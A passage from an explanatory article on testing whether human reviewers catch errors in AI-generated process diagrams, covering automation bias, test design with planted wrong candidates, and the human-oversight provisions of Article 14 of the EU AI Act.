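The programmers rejected more of the wrong outputs, but the experts were better at telling wrong from correct. The tasks were different, so this doesn't mean teachers make better reviewers than programmers. Within one firm, where everyone judges the same diagrams, the two measures would show whether a reviewer needs practice in recognising errors or is just too willing to approve.

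The test should record the final decision as well as any doubts, because a clerk who feels uneasy about Candidate C may still approve it. In *EduPanel*, experts often disagreed with a planted error but left their own rating unchanged. They revised 21% of their ratings when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right.

#### Testing a choice among several candidates

When reviewers choose among candidates, every set should include at least one plausible wrong diagram, unlike in the survey by Klievtsova and colleagues. Some sets should have no correct diagram. The firm can then measure how often reviewers choose correctly, and how often they reject sets with and without a correct diagram. Some sets should also include two correct diagrams with different levels of detail, such as Candidates A and B, and the scoring must accept either one. Varying the order of the diagrams and hiding which one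 the software ranked first also helps.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to stay aware that they may tend to rely too much on the system's output, which the article calls automation bias.

High-risk systems include those used to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. A tool that draws an invoice process would not normally qualify. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

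Making reviewers aware that a system can fail may not be enough. The students in Bahner and colleagues' study knew that the aid could fail, but most still followed its false diagnosis. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires more than awareness for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.
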